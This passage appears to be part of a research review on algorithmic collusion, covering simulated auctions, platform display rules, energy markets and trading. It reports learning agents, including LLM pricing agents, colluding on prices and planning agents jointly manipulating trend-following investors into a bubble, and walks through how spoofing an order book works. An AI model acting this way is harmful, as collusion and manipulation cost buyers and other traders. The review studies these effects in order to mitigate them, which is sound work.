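In 500 runs that revealed the winning bid, first-price bids ended close to the competitive level, typically at 0.90. When all bidders bid 0.90, each earns 0.05 on average. A bidder who raised its bid to 0.95 would win every auction but still earn 0.05, so it gains nothing by bidding higher.

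This matches the pricing simulations by Asker and colleagues, in which sellers that learned synchronously charged close to cost. In the auctions, bidders use the disclosed bid to learn how their other possible bids would have done. The disclosed bid isn't part of their state, so they can't respond to it in later rounds to punish each other.

### Google's version of the disclosure

Google introduced this kind of feedback when it moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. In September 2019, Bigler (2019) announced in *Rolling out first price auctions to Google Ad Manager partners* that, once the move was complete, buyers would receive the minimum bid to win after each auction. According to Google's release notes (2019), the switch took place in October and covered all traffic on its ad exchange by mid-December.

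Google's decision, which Banchio and Skrzypacz see as support for their result, is weak evidence because Google may have had other reasons for it. Bigler presents the feedback as a way to make auctions more transparent and help buyers decide when to bid more. He also reports that in Google's tests, publishers earned about the same or slightly more from first-price auctions than from second-price ones. The feedback was due to start only after the switch, so it probably doesn't explain why revenue held up. We may therefore learn little about Google's actual bidders from the collapse in the simulations.

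The change to first-price auctions also reduced one opportunity for manipulation. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, note that advertisers complained about opaque minimum prices in second-price auctions and worried that sellers were manipulating those prices. The winner of a first-price auction avoids this problem because it pays its own bid.

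However, the feedback also gives the platform a chance to mislead bidders, because they can't easily check it. If a platform told a losing bidder that it had needed to bid 0.50 to win when the true figure was 0.35, synchronous software would learn to bid too much. The platform in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations always tells the truth, so the simulations don't show how much a platform could gain by lying.

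### When bidders also remember the bids

Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders might respond to the disclosure by switching to software that remembers recent bids. Such bidders could learn to take turns winning. In a second-price auction, one would bid 0.95 and the other 0.05, then they would swap. The winner would pay only 0.05, while a bidder that tried to win out of turn would pay 0.95. In theory, this works even if bidders put little weight on future profits. With 19 possible bids, a discount factor of about 0.03 is enough.

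In *Artificial Intelligence & Data Obfuscation*, Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues (2023) tested bidders with memory and found that disclosure reduced revenue. In their simulated search-advertising auction, three advertisers compete for two slots, which bring five and two clicks. A click is worth 3 to the first advertiser, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. For each click, a winner pays the bid of the advertiser ranked just below it. The competitive benchmark for revenue is 10.

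They varied what the bidders could see and how they used it:

| Bidders' information and learning | Platform revenue |
|---|---|
| All past bids, used in both the state and the update | 7.20 |
| The same, but bidders place no value on future profit | 8.57 |
| All rivals' bids, used only in the update | Close to 8.76 |
| The price each bidder last paid, used only in the state | 7.79 |
| No information about rivals' bids | 8.76 |

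Hiding the bids raised revenue by 22%, from 7.20 to 8.76. But revenue was about the same whether bidders did not have the information or used it only to judge their past bids in hindsight. In this auction, disclosure lowered revenue because the bidders both could remember the bids and cared about future profit.

The middle advertiser caused most of the difference. With full information, it bid 1.20, just above what a click was worth to the lowest advertiser. The lowest advertiser bid 0.60 on average, so revenue was 5 × 1.20 + 2 × 0.60 = 7.20. Without information, the middle advertiser bid 1.51 on average, so the top advertiser paid more for its five clicks.

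When Decarolis and colleagues forced the middle advertiser to bid 1.60, the lowest advertiser raised its own bid, making the middle advertiser's clicks more expensive. Raising its bid cost the lowest advertiser nothing as long as it still lost. Bids returned to normal within a few auctions. This looks like punishment, but the bidders may just return to their earlier behavior after any disturbance, as many of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers did.

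Each setting had only 50 runs, and the size of the effect varied a lot between markets. Hiding bids raised revenue by 82% in another example with three slots. It raised revenue by 38% under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, which charges each winner for the value its presence takes from other bidders.

A search platform may therefore gain from hiding bids even if privacy is its stated reason. Decarolis and colleagues point out that Google keeps rivals' bids private in search auctions but decided to report the minimum winning bid in display auctions. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Competition and Informational Advantage in Digital Markets*, Decarolis, Pellegrinetti and colleagues find that platforms can use their superior information to raise revenue significantly.

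After trading closes, the film exchange could send each agent a similar report with the highest price at which that agent would have won a sale. This would support synchronous learning without showing the agent every rival's price. But the exchange couldn't stop the agent from storing the reports and reacting to them the next day. If the agent had only one close competitor, the report would also reveal that competitor's exact price.

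### A broader test with ten factors

The March 2026 version of Rawat's *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) varies many features of the auction and the software at once. The first experiment uses Q-learning bidders that all value the item at 1. Ten factors each have a low and a high setting, such as two or four bidders. Rawat ran 512 of the 1,024 possible combinations twice, for 1,024 observations of 100,000 auctions each.

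The regressions use effects coding, which labels the low setting −1 and the high setting +1. A coefficient is therefore half the difference between the two settings. Showing bidders the previous winning bid has a coefficient of 0.0182, so it raises revenue by 0.0364, or about 4.5% of the average revenue of 0.816. The same calculation for other factors gives:

| Change | Effect on revenue, as a share of the average |
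|---|---|
| Two bidders to four | +21.3% |
| Discount factor of 0 to 0.95 | −11.1% |
| Synchronous updating to asynchronous | +9.0% |
| No minimum price to a minimum of 0.50 | +6.1% |
| No information to the previous winning bid | +4.5% |
| Second-price auction to first-price | +0.8% (not statistically significant) |

Rawat put the previous winning bid into the bidders' state, not their updates, so the 4.5% gain comes from a test of memory rather than hindsight and only seems to support Banchio and Skrzypacz. Whether bidders learn synchronously is a separate factor, and its result appears to contradict the earlier one. The table of settings codes asynchronous updating as high, and the factor's coefficient is positive, at 0.0366.

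Averaging over very different auctions doesn't seem to explain the conflict. For first-price auctions with patient bidders and no memory, the sum of the fitted terms still favours asynchronous learning by about 0.09. Rawat ranks updating as the third most important influence on revenue but doesn't discuss its direction, so the two labels may be swapped. If the labels are correct, the benefit of hindsight depends on details of the simulation that researchers haven't yet identified.

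The two sets of simulations also differ in how much the auction format affects revenue. For two patient, asynchronous bidders, Rawat's fitted model predicts first-price revenue only about 0.02 below second-price revenue, while the gap in Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations is 0.71. Rawat's model explains only 42% of the variation in revenue and omits interactions among three factors, so it may miss a revenue collapse that occurs only under narrow conditions.

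The set-ups also differ in other ways. Rawat's bidders start by bidding entirely at random and experiment for most of the run, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's start with a 2.5% chance of a random bid and deliberately high estimates. Rawat also allows a bid of 1, which leaves the winner with no profit in a first-price auction. Banchio and Skrzypacz excluded it so that bidders always had a clear reason to compete.

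The small gain from showing the winning bid did not carry over to Rawat's second experiment, where bidders' values changed from one auction to the next and each bidder saw a private signal of what the item was worth. There, adding the previous winning bid to the state lowered revenue by about 22% of the average, nearly as much as two extra bidders raised it. All these bidders were patient and learned asynchronously, so they could respond to the previous winning bid but could not learn what other bids would have earned. The loss is consistent with collusion, but it could also arise because a larger table means each entry is updated less often, and Rawat does not claim that the bidders were coordinating.

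### Bidders that use other methods

The case for disclosing the winning bid is strongest if bidders would otherwise collude, and many would not. Bichler and colleagues reproduced Banchio and Skrzypacz's finding of low bids in first-price auctions, but found that changing the Q-learning settings could remove the collusion. It also disappeared when Q-learning bidders faced other common algorithms, including Exp3 and Thompson sampling. Exp3 picks bids at random but favours those that have earned more. Thompson sampling draws a possible payoff for each bid from its current probability estimates and picks the bid with the highest draw.

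These mixed groups moved towards the competitive equilibrium, although this could take thousands of auctions. Bichler and colleagues got similar results when bidders' values varied, as they do in real advertising auctions. They argue that if collusion is rare in a stable simulation, it is unlikely to emerge in a market that keeps changing. That argument is reasonable for collusion that depends on matching software, but their bidders learned by themselves and weren't programmed to collude.

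*Algorithmic Collusion And The Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024) models markets such as public tenders, where the lowest bid wins and collusion therefore means bidding high. Its reinforcement learning agents generally failed to coordinate unless the researchers engineered it. When coordination did occur, it relied heavily on self-reinforcing trends.

Low revenue is not good evidence of collusion either. Bichler and colleagues explain that the firms bidding for advertisers often try to maximise return on investment, which is profit divided by cost, instead of profit. With few bidders, this goal makes first-price auctions earn less than second-price ones even when all bidders play the competitive equilibrium. A platform whose revenue fell after it switched from second-price to first-price auctions could therefore mistake competitive bidding for collusion and publish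 winning bids to stop it.

Budgets can reverse which auction format earns more. Rawat also simulated "pacing" software, which raises or lowers its bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions and is common on large advertising platforms. With these bidders, first-price auctions earned 9% more than second-price auctions under one pacing method and 29% more under another. Tight budgets also held bids down. This could look like collusion in the revenue figures, but the remedy would be looser budgets, not more information about rivals.

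## Simulations in which a platform or grid operator leads

Besides reporting prices or bids, a platform can decide which offers buyers see, which changes how much a seller earns by charging a high price. Amazon can do this through its "buy box", which highlights particular offers to shoppers.

In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Mibuari and colleagues (2022) trained a platform to use this power against two Q-learning sellers. Their market follows Calvano and colleagues', with a cost of 1 per unit, but the sellers choose among only five prices, from 0.95 to 2.10. Each period the platform, as leader, looks at the two prices just posted and sets a ceiling. Shoppers can buy only from sellers at or below it. Brero and colleagues call this a threshold rule.

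### How the platform learns its rule

Each training episode has two phases:

1. The platform keeps one rule in place for 50,000 periods while the sellers experiment and learn how to price under it. The platform earns no reward in this phase.
2. The sellers stop learning and experimenting, and the market runs for another 30 periods. The platform's reward is the consumer surplus in those periods.

The platform then adjusts its rule and a new episode begins. Training lasts for 50 million periods, or about 1,000 episodes. The delay before the reward lets the platform judge a rule only by what sellers do once they have adapted to it. This matters because a strict rule can look bad at first, when it hides most of the offers that sellers make at random.

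Suppose one seller charges 1.24, the lowest available price above cost. According to the market's demand formula, its rival would earn 0.116 by matching that price and 0.122 by charging 1.53, so it would choose the higher price. Under a ceiling of 1.24, shoppers never see an offer at 1.53, so the rival would earn nothing by charging that much. Both sellers can learn this from their own profits.

In 50 runs, the learned rules raised consumer surplus to its maximum of about 0.94, or close to it. The demand formula gives these values for comparison:

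| Prices and display | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Monopoly price of 1.92, both sellers shown | 0.33 |
| Competitive price of 1.47, both sellers shown | 0.72 |
| Price of 1.24, one seller shown | 0.77 |
| Price of 1.24, both sellers shown | 0.94 |

Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest had earlier designed two display rules by hand. Their simpler rule shows shoppers only the cheaper seller. Their dynamic rule also uses past prices to pick the one seller to show, which makes pricing at cost an equilibrium if sellers are patient enough. Both rules raised surplus in Brero and colleagues' simulations, the dynamic rule by more, but neither matched the learned rules. One reason is that some shoppers would have preferred the product that isn't shown, so showing a single seller limits surplus to 0.77 unless that seller sells at a loss.

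The learned rules prevent collusion and also in effect cap prices. Sellers that charge 1.24 earn about half their competitive profit, which puts the collusion index at about −0.9. The model has no fixed costs and sellers can't leave, so it doesn't show what harm such thin margins might do.

The comparison may also make the learned rules look better than they are, because sellers had only 50,000 periods to learn under them, whereas under the hand-made rules they learned until their behaviour settled. Brero and colleagues then switched off experimentation, without which sellers would still have picked 61% of their prices at random. The shorter learning time probably matters little for a fixed ceiling, which blocks high prices however long sellers learn, but a ceiling that varies with the posted prices might allow collusion that takes longer to develop.

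A ceiling works whatever the reason for high prices. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a narrower intervention that detects and dismantles the punishments Q-learning agents use against each other. The argument rests on the assumption that learned punishments support every collusive outcome such agents settle on. Asker and colleagues' memoryless sellers reached high prices without punishing each other, so removing punishments may not be enough.

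### When the platform doesn't know sellers' costs

A ceiling just above cost fails if costs rise, because sellers can no longer trade profitably. Brero and colleagues tested their rules with costs of 1.38 and 1.67, and the single fixed ceiling did very badly. A ceiling that varied with posted prices did much better, provided training had included some random prices in the reward phase.

The October 2026 version of *Stackelberg POMDP* makes the problem harder. Both sellers have a cost of either 1 or 1.5, with equal probability. The platform never learns which, so it has to commit to one rule for both cases. There are 15 possible prices, from 1.00 to 2.10.

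| Rule | Surplus at cost 1 | Surplus at cost 1.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling of 1.55 | 0.643 | 0.643 | 0.643 |
| Clipped rule | 0.828 | 0.643 | 0.736 |
| Learned rules, mean of 25 runs | 0.805 | 0.590 | 0.697 |
| Learned rules, median of 25 runs | 0.843 | 0.643 | 0.743 |

The fixed ceiling can become the price that every seller charges. It has to be high enough for high-cost sellers, and low-cost sellers then also charged 1.55, although ordinary competition would have brought their price down to about 1.47.

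The clipped rule sets its ceiling at the lower of the two posted prices but keeps it between 1.31 and 1.55. If the sellers post 1.39 and 1.47, shoppers see only the cheaper one. If both post 1.31, shoppers see both, and neither seller gains by changing its price. Cutting to 1.24 would lower a seller's profit from 0.152 to 0.133, and raising its price would hide it from shoppers.

On average, the learned rules beat the fixed ceiling by 8.4% but did worse than the clipped rule, because five of the 25 training runs produced poor rules. The best learned rules scored 0.755. One of them differs from the clipped rule only for some pairs of unequal prices. Even so, low-cost sellers settled at 1.31 in all 25 tests of it, compared with 20 of 25 under the clipped rule. The difference comes from what sellers experience while they are still trying out prices. A platform with limited resources could reasonably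 start with the clipped rule, which is easy to explain and nearly as good as the best learned rules.

### Does publishing the rule help?

The benefit in these simulations comes from the platform's rule itself. In Brero and colleagues' experiments, sellers remember last period's prices whether or not the platform intervenes, and they never see its rule. The rule therefore changes how much a seller earns from a high price but gives sellers almost no new information, only what they can infer from their sales.

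The main theorem of *Stackelberg POMDP* covers followers that can query the leader's policy by presenting a situation and observing the leader's action. They don't need to see the policy's formula. Sellers on a platform make such a query whenever they post a pair of prices and observe the display decision, so ordinary trading gives Q-learning sellers all the access they need.

The leader must also answer the same query in the same way in both phases. Otherwise a platform could teach sellers that only low prices get displayed, then change the rule once they had stopped learning. *Stackelberg POMDP* demonstrates this kind of manipulation by the leader in a separate experiment. The programmer can rule it out in a simulation. Publishing the rule in a real market would let sellers and regulators check that the platform was following it, which may be a better reason to publish than helping sellers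 learn.

Publishing the display rule could also save sellers time in training their software. Training for 50,000 periods on the live film exchange would take 137 years, but sellers that knew the rule could train in a simulation instead.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023), in *Oracles & Followers*, come close to modelling this. They train a follower on many leader policies, so that it can adapt to a new one after seeing the leader's answers to a few queries. This greatly reduced the training needed. But they also prove that a leader using reinforcement learning can fail if followers respond perfectly at once, because the leader never sees them adapt. A platform might face this problem with a rule that hides any price above 1.55. If sellers obeyed immediately, the platform would never see a higher price, so it could not learn from experience what the threat achieves. The queries solve this by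 making the platform's answers to such prices part of its training.

Announcements seem to do less when they don't affect profits. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) compares regulators in a market where a DeepSeek language model runs the sellers. A regulator that only added warnings to the sellers' instructions reduced prices, but in several runs they stayed above the competitive level. A regulator that changed the sellers' payoffs brought the collusion index down to 0.080 under the instructions that had previously produced the highest prices. This result supports changing incentives over issuing warnings, but the study doesn't test whether announcing the payoff change made it more effective. A direct test would apply the same display rule to two groups of sellers and tell only one group what the rule was.

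### Public indicators in a local energy market

Electricity operators often broadcast information about the whole system. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (Salazar-Peña, Tabares and González-Mancera, 2026) simulates a local market in which eight participants, including a hospital, a shopping mall and a solar farm, generate, store and trade electricity. A standard 34-node test network connects them, and they can also trade with the main grid.

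The market platform is the leader. It shows every agent recent prices and trading volumes, along with ten indicators of the system's condition, such as congestion, price volatility and the gap between supply and demand. Agents keep their own demand forecasts and battery levels private. The shared information is meant to let them coordinate without negotiating or messaging each other.

Price alone can be a poor signal for this purpose. If thousands of batteries respond to the same low price by charging at once, they create a new peak in demand. Broadcasting can cause this harm without any collusion or manipulation, and Salazar-Peña and colleagues add the other indicators partly to avoid it.

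They report that agents that learned separately achieved 91.7% of the coordination of a centralised benchmark, in which one controller sees everything and makes every decision. The figure appears to come from dividing the separate agents' average reward, 2,998, by the controller's highest reward, 3,272. It isn't a ratio of coordination scores, which measure how closely supply matches demand. The physical and market results are more mixed:

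| Result | Central controller | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 3,144 | 2,998 |
| Coordination score (1 is perfect balance) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average market price | 110.7 | 253.9 |
| Share of energy traded locally | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average energy balance (kWh) | −4.5 | −58.0 |
| Standard deviation of the balance (kWh) | 57.4 | 39.1 |

The separate agents relied more on the main grid, but did so predictably, which would make them easier for its operator to plan around.

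The study doesn't show how much the broadcast contributed, because the indicators also enter the agents' rewards. In simplified form, an agent receives:

reward = own performance × (1 + system health × own contribution) − penalties

System health is a weighted sum of the indicators. If an agent's own performance is worth 10 and its contribution is 0.5, it receives 14 before penalties when system health is 0.8, but only 12 when system health is 0.4. Even an agent that couldn't see the indicators would therefore have a reason to learn behaviour that improved them. Salazar-Peña and colleagues compare three learning algorithms and three ways of training, but they don't compare the results with those from a market that hides the indicators or leaves them out of the rewards, so their evidence doesn't establish the claim that the signals are sufficient for coordination.

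Salazar-Peña and colleagues attribute the high price to agents bidding aggressively to secure supply when no central controller guarantees it. The reward may also have contributed, because one of its indicators, called social welfare, is the price of each trade multiplied by its quantity. Selling 100 kWh at 250 counts for more than twice as much as selling the same energy at 110, although the higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. By this measure, the separate agents produced more welfare than the central controller (about 44,500 compared with 33,000), but Salazar-Peña and colleagues accept that high prices inflated the figure.

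The agents may also be colluding, since they share a bonus that can rise with prices. The study did not test for this by forcing an agent to undercut the others, and it has no competitive benchmark from which to calculate a collusion index. It uses "cooperation" to mean a stable grid and a high reward, and a market can have both while buyers overpay.

Public reputation scores can also enable manipulation. An agent could build up a good score through many small trades and then default on a large one. Salazar-Peña and colleagues discuss this risk, citing earlier research, but don't simulate an agent that tries it. They leave the effect of false signals for future work.

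### Generators that see every local price

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou do test for collusion, in a market where the operator publishes prices but not bids. Their August 2026 study has four generators on a seven-node network. In each round:

1. Each generator submits a schedule of prices for successive blocks of its output. The lowest possible schedule starts at its true cost, and the agent learns how steeply to raise it.
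2. The operator meets demand as cheaply as it can according to those bids, without overloading any line.
3. The operator pays each generator the price at its own node. When lines are full, prices can differ between nodes.

A generator then sees its own output, its own profit and the price at every node, but it doesn't see rivals' bids or profits and can't work them out from the prices. Alberta's operator, by contrast, has published generators' offers.

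They trained the agents in 18 versions of the market, with three levels of demand, three degrees of difference in generators' costs, and line limits either on or off. The mark-up is:

(average price − price if everyone bid true cost) / price if everyone bid true cost

Mark-ups were generally modest without line limits. With limits, they were substantially higher, and they rose further when demand was high and generators' costs were similar. The generators' capacities help explain this. Together they can produce 157 MW, while the highest demand is 96 MW. Without line limits, any three of them could supply the whole market. With limits, customers at some nodes may have to rely on a particular generator, which can then charge more without help from its rivals.

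Comparing prices with true cost can't separate this local market power from collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore examined three of the markets with line limits more closely. They forced one generator to bid for the highest immediate profit and watched how the others responded. They also retrained the agents with very little memory or concern for the future. Finally, they made all the generators take turns choosing their most profitable bid, to see whether an initial gain would turn into a loss for everyone.

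In both low-demand markets, the results were consistent with collusion. Rivals lowered their bids after the forced deviation, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and later raised them again. The turn-taking test also produced early gains followed by generally lower profits. In the medium-demand market, the deviating generator kept its gain and none of the tests showed evidence of collusion, even though prices were above the competitive level.

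The retraining result is the most useful for deciding what to publish. Agents retrained with little memory or patience no longer punished deviations, but their bids did not fall consistently, so much of the high price seems to come from the network. Hiding past prices might weaken retaliation without making electricity much cheaper, and building more transmission capacity might help buyers more. But the test changed memory and patience together, so it doesn't show the effect of hiding prices alone.

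The two-of-three result also doesn't show how often collusion occurs, because Seredyński and Tsaousoglou chose markets that looked suspicious and were suitable for testing. The agents also had help beyond the published prices during training. Each learned with a "critic", a second neural network that evaluated its actions and could use joint information about the market. The agents bid separately after training, but rival companies wouldn't normally train their software on shared data, so it isn't clear that their agents would learn the same punishments from public prices alone.

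### A regulator that learns

An operator worried about collusion might train a regulator to intervene. Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied this approach in a simulated market where agents use batteries to buy and sell electricity. The agents learned from past market prices and their own payoffs, and quickly reached outcomes that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin argue that the cause could be too little exploration rather than sophisticated strategy.

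Abada and Lambin's regulator was also a learning agent, and it seems to have made things worse in at least the 2020 draft of their study. Brero and colleagues write in a preprint of their platform paper that the regulator in that draft failed and left welfare lower than under collusion, but their conference paper omits the criticism. Abada and Lambin are more optimistic in their revised summary of March 2022, concluding that a regulator "may succeed" by enforcing decentralised learning or by intervening in the right way while the agents learn.

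The failure is therefore evidence against only one regulator rather than regulation by learning agents in general, but it does show that giving a leader a good objective and letting it learn isn't enough. Brero and colleagues' experiments suggest why. Some of their platforms learned alongside the sellers and collected a reward every period, without waiting for the sellers to adapt. These platforms did no better than Johnson and colleagues' dynamic rule, although they could choose from the same threshold rules as the successful platforms. This is probably because they judged each rule by the prices of sellers that were still responding to earlier rules.

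## Trading simulations: public order books, false signals and collusion

Financial exchanges usually publish far more than the film exchange is considering. A trader there submits a limit order, which gives a quantity and the highest price the trader will pay or the lowest they will accept. If nobody accepts that price, the order waits in the order book, a list of outstanding offers that other traders can see.

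Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, illustrate the danger with a small book. The third column here leaves out one order, which its owner intends to cancel:

| Side | Price | Units without the false order | Units with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 101.12 | 4 | 4 |
| Sell | 101.10 | 15 | 15 |
| Sell | 101.04 | 20 | 20 |
| Sell | 101.03 | 8 | 8 |
| Buy | 101.01 | 3 | 3 |
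| Buy | 101.00 | 0 | 200 |
| Buy | 100.99 | 11 | 11 |
| Buy | 100.98 | 18 | 18 |

Sellers offer 47 units at these prices. The false order makes buyers seem to want 232 units instead of 32, so other traders may conclude that the price is about to rise. Placing such an order is called spoofing, which US law has banned since 2010.

The false order carries little risk because anyone who wants to sell will first fill the bids for three units at 101.01. If those bids are filled, the spoofer cancels its order and places a new one at a lower price. It profits from units that it bought earlier and sells after the price has risen.

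In these simulations, the exchange is the leader because it decides how much of the order book to publish. It reports every order accurately, but one trader has placed a misleading order.

### How a false order changes a bid

Wang and colleagues simulate two kinds of honest trader, both of which receive noisy estimates of what the asset is worth. One kind ignores the book and asks for a random profit margin. The other reads the book and uses recent orders to estimate the chance that a bid at each price will succeed. These book-readers are not reinforcement learners, because they learn from everyone's orders rather than from their own rewards. For a bid at price p, the estimate is

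chance of success = S / (S + R)

S is the number of past bids at p or less that led to a trade, plus the number of sell orders at p or less. R is the number of bids at p or more that failed. The trader then chooses the price with the highest expected gain, which is the chance of success multiplied by the difference between the asset's value and the price.

Suppose the asset is worth 101.10 to a book-reader. For a bid of 101.00, S is 8 and R is 4, so the expected gain is 0.10 × 8/12, or about 0.067. For a bid of 101.02, S is 9 and R is 3, so the expected gain is lower, at 0.08 × 9/12, or 0.060, and the trader bids 101.00.

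A spoofer now adds the equivalent of 20 failed bids at 101.00. The expected gain from bidding 101.00 drops to 0.10 × 8/32, or 0.025. The false bids are below 101.02, so they don't count against it, and the trader raises its bid to that price. Other book-readers see this higher bid and may raise theirs too.

### What spoofing costs

Spoofing works only if traders read the order book, so Wang and colleagues first checked whether they would. Traders could choose among seven strategies that ignore the book and four that read it, and the researchers looked for mixtures of strategies in which nobody would gain by switching. In most of the markets, some traders read the book. Total gains from trade were generally higher when traders could read the book than when nobody could, and prices tracked the asset's value more closely.

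They then added a spoofer that kept an order for 200 units just below the best bid. For each mixture that included book-readers, they ran 20,000 pairs of simulations, identical except that one of each pair included the spoofer. Spoofing raised prices in every market, and by more with 28 traders than with 65.

With 28 traders, book-readers lost a combined 184 on average, while traders who ignored the book gained 19. With 65 traders, book-readers lost 238 and the others gained 40. The net losses were about 0.9% and 0.5% of the most that trade could have produced.

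The spoofer itself gained little. When it traded a single unit in the smaller market, it earned 206.1 on average, compared with 201.8 for the same strategy without false orders. Spoofing seems to destroy much more value than the spoofer gains, though this comparison is rough because the losses come from a separate experiment.

Some of the model's assumptions make spoofing easier than it would be in practice. The spoofer reacts instantly, so nobody ever trades with its false order. That order is also for 200 units, which a real exchange might well notice, because genuine orders averaged 12 units on each side of the book in the smaller market and 30 in the larger one. The size seems to matter, because *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) found in a separate simulation that false orders harmed fast traders that predict prices from the book, and that larger orders did more harm, up to a limit.

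Finally, Wang and colleagues let honest traders change strategy in response to the spoofer. Fewer of them read the order book, but in most markets some still did. Spoofing generally lowered the total gains from trade, but markets where some traders read the book did better than markets where none did. Closing the book entirely would probably hurt honest traders more than the spoofing does.

### Hiding the best prices

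*A Cloaking Mechanism to Mitigate Market Manipulation* (2018) proposes a compromise in which the exchange hides a fixed number of price levels on each side of the book, starting with the best, and shows the rest. In the version Wang and colleagues tested, the exchange also reports every completed trade immediately.

If the exchange hid one level of the example book, traders would no longer see the bids at 101.01 or the offers at 101.03. The best genuine bid in view would be 100.99, so the spoofer would have to place its order at 100.98 instead of 101.00. An order at the lower price would affect fewer of the prices that book-readers consider. The spoofer also couldn't see how many orders stood between its own and the next seller.

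Wang and colleagues hid zero, one, two or four levels of the order book in three kinds of market, each with 64 honest traders and one trader that could choose to spoof. Hiding levels greatly reduced price distortion and the profit from spoofing. The potential spoofer placed false orders less often in most settings and stopped altogether in some. This result is the most direct evidence that showing participants less can reduce manipulation.

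The effect of hiding levels of the order book on honest traders' earnings depends on how quickly information goes out of date. In the two markets with small or medium shocks to the asset's value, honest traders earned more in total with one or two levels hidden than with a full book and a spoofer. In the market with large shocks, hiding even one level left them worse off. A hidden order there could be useless or misleading by the time it came into view. Hiding four levels could also lead many traders to stop reading the book.

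A spoofer might get round cloaking by probing, which means placing small orders at higher prices until a hidden bid becomes visible. Wang and colleagues found that this usually took several attempts in each time step and sometimes left the spoofer with unwanted units, so they conclude that probing isn't an easy way round cloaking. But in one of their market equilibria with medium shocks and one hidden level, a single attempt per step was enough to beat the spoofer's previous profit.

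The benefit also depends on where spoofers place their orders. In Wang and colleagues' model, they place them just behind the best visible price. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) describes a 2013 analysis of real trading that found spoof orders deep in the book, where cloaking would leave them visible. Such orders would barely fool the book-readers in the model, but they could mislead traders who compare the total volume on each side.

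Exchanges could also try to detect spoofing or charge a fee for cancelling orders, but neither is easy. Detecting spoofing requires proving intent, and traders usually cancel orders for innocent reasons. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which traders cancelled 95% of limit orders on the Nasdaq exchange. A fee would discourage spoofers, but also honest traders who keep offers on the book.

The film exchange could avoid most of this problem by requiring the large seller to honour its posted price. The seller would then have to sell at any false price it posted. The rule wouldn't stop it from dumping film to drive the agents out, because dumping uses genuine offers.

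### Speculators that learn to hold back

Cloaking leaves completed trades visible, and traders can collude using only the price. Suppose two speculators know that an asset priced at 100 is worth 110, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. If each maximizes its own profit, they buy 3.33 units each, the price rises to 106.67 and each earns about 11.1. If both hold back and buy 2.5 units each, the price rises only to 105 and each earns 12.5.

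In this setting, speculators collude by trading less on their private information. This leaves the price further from the asset's true value, so other investors learn less from it. Each speculator also has an incentive to cheat. One that bought 3.75 units while the other bought 2.5 would earn about 14.1 and move the price to 106.25.

The other speculator might not recognise this as cheating, because markets also contain noise traders, who buy and sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. If noise traders bought 1.25 units, the price would reach 106.25 without anyone cheating. Product sellers face the same monitoring problem when they see only a noisy market price.

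In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) trained Q-learning speculators in a market of this kind. Each speculator chooses its order using the asset's current value and last period's value and price, but without information about what the noise traders will do. A market maker sets the price. The market also includes a large group of investors who buy less as the price rises but don't respond to news about the asset's value.

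In a wide range of conditions, the speculators earned more than they would have under competition, and they did so in two ways. When there was little noise trading and prices followed the asset's value only loosely, they learned a price-trigger strategy. They held back while the price stayed near the level they expected, but after a large deviation they all traded aggressively, which cut everyone's profit. This resembles Green and Porter's price wars.

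Collusion through price triggers requires that prices reveal cheating and that informed trades have only a small effect on the price, since otherwise there would be little profit to protect. Dou and colleagues prove that these conditions can't both hold when noise trading is heavy or when prices follow the asset's value closely, so fully rational speculators couldn't sustain this kind of collusion there.

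The Q-learning speculators still earned collusive profits there because of a bias in how they learned. An aggressive order makes a large profit when noise traders push the price in a helpful direction and a large loss when they push it the other way. After a few bad results, the agent's estimate of that order's value falls and it stops using the order, so it never finds out that it was unlucky. If the agent is lucky instead, it keeps using the order, and later results bring the estimate back down. Over time, the agent drops more of the aggressive orders and keeps the cautious ones.

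This is similar to the lock-in that Chica and colleagues describe for sellers, with noise as an additional cause of wrong estimates. The two kinds of collusion respond very differently to market conditions:

| | Price trigger | Biased learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where it arises | Little noise, and prices that follow value loosely | Heavy noise, or prices that follow value closely |
| Effect of less noise | More collusion | Less collusion |
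| Effect of more patient agents | More collusion | Little change |
| Main source of the extra profit | Investors who don't respond to news | Noise traders |

Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that profits were collusive at low and high levels of noise but not in between. The noise in this model comes from real trades, so it makes profits more random as well as making cheating harder to spot. Rounding or delaying the published price would hide cheating without affecting profits in the same way, so the result doesn't show that an exchange should make its published prices moderately noisy. Those changes might weaken price triggers without strengthening the learning bias, but testing this would require an experiment that varied only the published price.

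All the speculators used the same algorithm with the same settings, which Dou and colleagues say helps collusion but isn't necessary for it. They also argue that no speculator would want to switch to better software, because the others would follow and everyone's profit would shrink. This argument is not very convincing, because a speculator would be tempted to upgrade much as a cartel member is tempted to cheat, and would resist only if it expected rivals to catch up quickly.

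### Building a bubble together

The speculators in that market exploit other traders by holding back, without trying to mislead anyone. In a 2025 follow-up working paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji let the software plan ahead, so it could anticipate how today's trades would change later conditions. They also added trend-following investors, who buy after the price rises and sell after it falls.

The planning agents learned to work together to manipulate these investors. Suppose, for illustration, that good news raises an asset's value from 100 to 110. The speculators buy heavily and push the price to 112. Trend followers see the rise and buy too, pushing the price to 120. The speculators then sell at inflated prices, and the price falls back to 110. Goldstein reports that simpler Q-learning agents, which react to past results without planning, behaved differently.

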